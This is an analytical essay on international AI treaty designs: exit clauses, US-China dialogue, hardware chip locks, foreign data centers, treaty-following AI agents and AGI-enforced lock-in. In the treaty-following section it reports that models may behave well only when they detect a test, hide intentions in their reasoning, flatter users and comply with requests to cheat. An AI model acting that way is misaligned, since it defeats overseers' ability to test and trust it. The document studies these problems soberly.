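A weakness of Finke's plan is that the limits end if the parties disagree, whereas under the MIRI draft they stay in place. A government that wants to be free of the cap in Finke's plan only has to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. All 32 NATO members and China would have to agree. If each of these 33 governments independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting, they would all agree only 18 percent of the time. Even if the allies voted together, China would have an effective veto. Finke suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent is enough.

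### Four months to catch up

Any party could leave Finke's agreement early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outside country that acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data center. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, while the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one takes twelve. Finke uses the shorter figure so that a member's notice period would end before the outsider's data center is ready.

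The calculation allows no time for members to notice the construction. If a member discovered the site two months after work began and gave notice immediately, the outsider could start training two months before that member was free. But the outsider would only be reaching the scale at which the members already trained, and they could prepare larger runs in the meantime, so two months might not matter much. Finke points out that construction could become faster, and that good monitoring of chips would give earlier warning and so allow a longer notice period.

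Finke's four-month exit is meant to let members respond to an outsider, but it also lets a member escape its promises to the other members. MIRI's notice period is three times as long because it is meant to prevent such escapes. The MIRI draft would instead have members stop an outsider by denying it chips or, as a last resort, attacking it.

### Preparing for the end date

A fixed term encourages AI developers to prepare for its end, as Finke acknowledges. Those who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final years getting ready for larger training runs, because a cap on training doesn't stop them from buying chips. If a company doubled its computing capacity every year, it would have 32 times as much after five years, and a training run that once took three months would take less than three days. AI capability could therefore jump more right after the agreement ended than in any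 single year without it.

In a modest parallel from naval history, Japan's navy began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, more than two years before the Washington treaty expired, and started building it in 1937.

Finke answers that the parties could extend the restrictions to cover preparation, though this would make them harder to enforce. Raising the cap gradually would make the change less abrupt, but his plan provides for that only if the parties agree on conditions, and the worst preparation would happen when they seemed unlikely to agree. An approaching end date would also give companies an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

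A treaty with no end date reduces this problem without removing it. The MIRI draft lets factories keep making AI chips if inspectors track them, so the stock could grow for years and would be available if the agreement collapsed. Developers would not know when that might happen, so preparing for it would be a worse investment. The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips. MIRI chose a long halt because it doubts that five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and because governments can shorten a long pause more easily than they can extend a short one. The second reason is persuasive only if governments that want to end the halt early need the consent of those that don't.

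### A 20-year halt and a conditional one

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan rather than a drafted treaty, and it falls between these two designs. Its first phase would prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years by banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their controlled environments, and by requiring licences for large models. Developers would have little reason at the start to prepare for an end date 20 years away, but the halt would have to last through at least four American presidential elections.

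The plan relies on independent national regulators, but China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials there have often protected profitable companies from national rules. A Chinese laboratory might exceed the limits with local help even if the central government never decided to withdraw, and no exit clause or notice period would apply.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would let AI safety institutes pause dangerous projects. Until the institutes called a halt, developers could keep building larger models under supervision, so governments would find the treaty easier to sign than an immediate halt. But the duty to stop would first apply when AI was close to becoming dangerous, and probably also close to being most valuable to its owner. A government could then try to avoid a pause without withdrawing from the treaty, by disputing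 the test results or pressing its own institute to call the risk acceptable.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

All of these proposals except the Council of Europe convention need the United States and China, which have so far agreed to much less. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the same deadline for the next exchange.

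It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, so it was probably not yet operating. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's account, which draws on Bessent and Xinhua, describes their understanding about human control of military decisions but no separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have missed the deadline.

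Neither government would have to give notice to stop taking part. China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. A reporting channel can fail just as easily if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both governments might still find an AI incident channel useful during a crisis, but these episodes suggest that it could go unanswered when they need it most.

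A dialogue could still prepare for a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in which the two governments begin with a joint declaration. They then open secure communications, tell each other in advance about major training runs, and test ways of verifying how chips are used, all before any ban takes effect. The September agreement covers secure communications but, judging by the published accounts, not advance notice of training runs. The Straits Times reported that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

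## Technical means of making a limit hard to undo

A government that left any of these agreements would still have its chips, its trained models and the engineers who run them. Some researchers therefore want to build limits into hardware or software, so that leaving an agreement would not by itself remove them.

### Chips that need several governments' permission

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could enforce rules on the chip's use, for instance by blocking a training run above a compute cap. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set those rules.

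In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie explain how states could share that power. During assembly, the manufacturer would store each approving government's digital key in the security processor, which would accept new rules only if all of those governments had signed them. Each set of rules would also expire after a fixed time, such as three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the owner had not installed newly signed rules by then, the chip would lock or fall back on basic rules that allowed only small computations.

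Requiring every signature would let one government shut down everyone's chips, so Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. For example, five governments might have to renew permission every three months, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing each time. Requiring all five signatures would lock the chips at least once in 64 percent of years. Requiring only three to extend the old rules would reduce that to about 0.5 percent. The risk would be higher in a crisis, because allies would probably refuse together.

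Governments could also abuse the extension rule. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules, report some chips as lost, and secretly extend the old rules for those chips in a hidden data center. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could hold up an extension to extract concessions from the third.

Rivals would also have to trust the people who make the device. One solution is to fit two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling might stop a state from equipping a large secret data center with altered devices, but a single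 one could be enough to steal a powerful model.

Manufacturers already sell security processors and tamper-resistant hardware, but the full system was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. They expected commercial designs to fall short of what rival states would need. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips while the parties develop tamper-resistant controls. Governments may also resist such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected security risks in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that its products contained any kill switch.

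### Leaving, or going to war, with locked chips

Under the MIRI draft, a state could expel the inspectors and keep using its chips. If the chips were locked, it would lose the use of them within one renewal period once the other approvers withheld their signatures. It could make new chips without the lock, but that would take time, and the others could react. Aarne and Petrie note that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Escaping the limit would therefore be slow even for the United States and China, and slower still for countries that import everything. A state could still use older chips that have no locks.

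The holder of a locked chip may also be able to remove the restriction. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the casing would resist attack indefinitely without inspections. If one state secretly unlocked its own chips, its rival's would stay locked, and the first state could refuse to sign any change that unlocked them. If the limit relied on verification alone, the rival could respond as soon as it discovered the breach.

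For this reason, Aarne and Petrie prefer verification to locks. In their model, a state can keep the existing balance of power or break the agreement and race, and the loser of a race gets nothing. If winning is worth 1.5 times the existing balance and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice the existing balance, the threshold falls to 56 percent. A successful cheater is more likely to exceed these thresholds under locks than under verification. Aarne and Petrie make an exception if a few hours of unrestricted computing could decide the outcome, but they did not find that plausible at the time.

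War would put the locks under the most strain. Inspections would stop, and each side would have specialists, time and a strong motive to unlock its chips. Each could also try to disable the other's chips by refusing to renew permission. An army that expected this would look for a way around the locks before the war, or keep its most important systems on unrestricted hardware.

Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent, from peacetime. Moscow kept the launch codes for the roughly 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads in Ukraine until Ukraine gave the warheads up. Ukraine could not use them at once, though it might have replaced the controls eventually. In wartime, a lock on AI chips would probably also delay a determined holder without stopping it, but nobody knows for how long.

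### Infrastructure in third countries

Another approach is to keep the hardware in third-country data centers, which Scher and colleagues mention. The owner would use its machines remotely, while the host country controlled the buildings and electricity and could switch the machines off. The owner couldn't expel the inspectors, because they would be outside its territory.

If a state kept its AI data centers in a host country that enforced the treaty, leaving the treaty would mean losing everything held there. This would not require an untested chip. Companies already run data centers in foreign countries, but giving a host the duty to enforce an AI treaty is still only an idea. States would be reluctant to put military or intelligence systems there, and the arrangement would not cover the systems they kept at home.

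Part of this leverage already exists in chipmaking. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain. Chip factories and their machines are slow to build, so these countries could bargain with a leading AI power during a period of rapid progress. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Such measures would cut off new chips but not affect those a state already had.

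Keeping key assets abroad slows a state that leaves an agreement only until it can replace them. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear agreement with the major powers. It kept some of its centrifuges, and after the United States left the agreement in 2018, it built up a new stock. A country that held its data centers abroad but could make advanced chips at home could similarly rebuild its computing capacity.

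Assets held abroad can be kept from a country at war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of them in Belgium. But the prospect of sanctions had not prevented the invasion, and the countries holding the reserves had sided with Ukraine. A neutral host might refuse to act against a great power. A host country could also be attacked, and Taiwan, which has the most leverage over chips, is the most exposed.

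### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Locked chips and foreign data centers do little to control what an army or ministry does with a permitted model. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an instruction would breach a designated treaty. It adapts an earlier proposal for "law-following AI", which would refuse instructions that breach domestic law.

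The article argues that states will need something of this kind because an agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty without orders when the breach was useful. The government might then be unable to convince other states that it had not ordered the breach. In experiments the article cites, machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

The parties would first agree on an official treaty text as the agents' reference. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, an agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for provisions that the action might breach, compare plausible readings of them and estimate the likelihood of a breach. If this likelihood exceeded the legal risk the parties had agreed to accept, the agent would refuse and might suggest an alternative. A full analysis of every action would take too much computing, so agents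 could reserve it for doubtful cases or consult a store of earlier decisions.

To interpret disputed wording, the agents could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, the treaty could set its own rules and create an arbitral body whose rulings the agents would consult. Rival powers would probably need the second option, because American and Chinese agents might each favour the reading that suited their own government. The arbitrators would then be very powerful, since one ruling could change every agent's behaviour at once.

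The state that deployed an AI agent would be responsible for the agent's acts. The paper rejects making agents legal persons, which it considers unnecessary and possibly harmful. Instead, it would apply the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which set out when conduct counts as a state's own, to the acts of a state's AI agents. States could confirm this interpretation in the treaty, though the paper argues that the system could work without that.

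### What treaty-following agents cannot yet do

Current AI systems can imitate some of the legal skills involved. In a 2025 moot court competition, judges who did not know that AI had written some of the briefs gave those briefs average to superior marks, a few of them close to perfect. The judges praised the briefs' organization but found their legal analysis weaker. The American company Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on material that includes the law of war, but such training is far from a guarantee that the model will follow a treaty.

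Many of the problems that *Treaty-Following AI* describes as unsolved are about reliability. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and models still cite legal authorities that do not exist. A model may also behave well only when it detects a test. Developers or governments could bias an agent through its training or hidden instructions, so each party would have to verify that the other's agents were running in the agreed form and stayed that way.

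An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not follow that method in their answers. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which could produce strained legal readings that favour the users' government. If developers penalize a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, it may learn to hide them. The article leaves open whether states should insist on faithful explanations or accept an agent whose decisions are predictable and satisfy all parties.

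Treaty-following agents would do less than locked chips to make leaving a treaty difficult, because the government that runs them could retrain or replace them. If the rule covered only some of its agents, the government might not even have to leave the treaty, because it could give the forbidden task to another department's agents. The article's suggestion that treaty-following agents could make some promises nearly irrevocable seems too strong unless the other parties also control the hardware or can continuously check which agents the government uses.

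Neither condition is likely to hold in a war. The Pentagon has already treated the possibility of Claude refusing a task in combat as a security risk, and it would have little reason to be more tolerant if a treaty required the refusal. In peacetime, treaty-following agents would still make accidental breaches less likely, and a government that wanted to cheat would have to alter its agents, which might leave evidence.

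### AI that enforces rules for very long periods

More advanced AI might remove some of these weaknesses. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve and enforce a chosen set of rules for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper uses the term for AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

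The argument starts with storing what a treaty's drafters intended. Lawyers who interpret an old treaty can't ask its drafters about cases they never considered. An AI system that had learned the drafters' intentions in detail could give an answer, and its owners could keep exact copies in many places. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent.

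The rules would also need loyal enforcers. Today's institutions depend on officials and soldiers who have their own aims, but AI systems could do all the essential work instead. An institution could test these systems in simulated crises and frequently reset them to a trusted state. For important decisions, it could restart the original version and ask it whether its successors were still following the rules.

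Finally, the institution would have to survive the kinds of threats that have brought down past governments, such as invasion, revolt, disputed successions and social changes caused by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could prevent all of these, partly by watching anyone who might build a rival. They assume that most of the world's powers would agree to create it.

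*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Its case depends on people learning to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do, and it admits that it cannot rule out every way the AI's goals might drift. Majority voting among copies of the AI helps with random faults, but it would not catch a mistake that every copy made, such as misreading a rule in the same way. An earlier essay, *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, called its own version of the argument "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it still rests on reasoning about technology that does not exist.

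The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that two countries could make all their military and police AI obey a treaty between them, and that each could confirm this by examining the internal workings of the other's systems. If the treaty capped compute, a government that wanted to break the cap would face enforcement by its own forces. That would be a far stronger barrier than any exit clause, but it requires a much better understanding of how AI models work inside. Each government would also have to give up final control of its armed forces.

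MacAskill argues more broadly that events this century could have predictable effects for as long as civilization lasts, even if they might easily have gone another way. He calls this persistent path-dependence. It does not require a perfect system from the start, because a government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

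That process works only if each stage makes the next one safer. If every stage carried a 10 percent risk of losing control, a government would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero with further stages. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, including better surveillance and longer lives for rulers, but no government in history has kept this up for long.

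### Permanent mistakes and powerful enforcers

Strong enforcement preserves a rule even when the rule is wrong. An AI system that enforced a fixed compute cap would keep the cap in place even after better training methods had made it far too loose. A limit that proved unnecessary could hold back medicine and science for just as long. Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. Its founders would still have to choose an amendment rule, and a bad choice would be much harder to correct than in existing institutions.

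The other objection is that whoever runs the enforcement gains power over everyone else. An institution that can stop any forbidden AI project has to watch for such projects everywhere, and its leaders could use the same surveillance against critics or rivals. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI poses a serious danger of global dictatorship and that the people most likely to become dictators would be unusually cruel. An institution set up to control AI could give such a person the means to become a dictator.

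Chip locks raise the same concern on a smaller scale. Aarne and Petrie would put them only in specialized AI chips, not in personal devices, and would always allow small computations. They also suggest that a chip might need a licence from only one of several major states, so that no government could disable it unless all the others agreed. That would protect owners from a hostile government, but it would also let a single friendly government keep a cheater's chips running.

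### Expiry dates, staged relaxation and shared control

MacAskill's main remedy for permanent mistakes is the sunset clause. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse after a period such as 20 years unless legislators or governments reauthorize them. Because AI could speed up events, the period might end after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. MacAskill's more practical example is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms opened after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network.

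His own account of lock-in reveals a weakness in this remedy, because twenty years may be long enough for those in power to make sure that the renewal vote goes their way. A sunset clause therefore protects against honest mistakes better than against a government determined to stay in control. It also gives AI developers a date to prepare for, as in Finke's plan.

If the parties fail to agree, expiring chip permissions tighten the restriction, because chips stop working when their permissions run out, whereas a sunset clause ends the limit. Parties that feared an unregulated race would prefer expiring permissions, and those that feared a permanent halt would prefer a sunset clause.

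Staged relaxation would start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence accumulated. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" that would block every computation above a moderate threshold, then add exceptions for types of work that proved safe. Owners would know that no later update could make the rules stricter. But whoever approved the exceptions could not withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous, force owners to install a security fix, or lower the threshold as training methods improved. Because a ratchet can only loosen the rules, it suits a limit that starts out much too strict.

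Shared control is the best protection against abuse by a single enforcer. If every major state must sign a change, none can rewrite the rules for its own benefit. But requiring unanimity also makes mistakes harder to correct. Aarne and Petrie observe that new restrictions would have to wait until the most risk-tolerant approver agreed. Relaxing a restriction would likewise require the consent of the most cautious one.

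Shared control also depends on the approvers remaining roughly equal in power. If one became much stronger than the rest, the others would still have their keys but might be afraid to refuse to sign.
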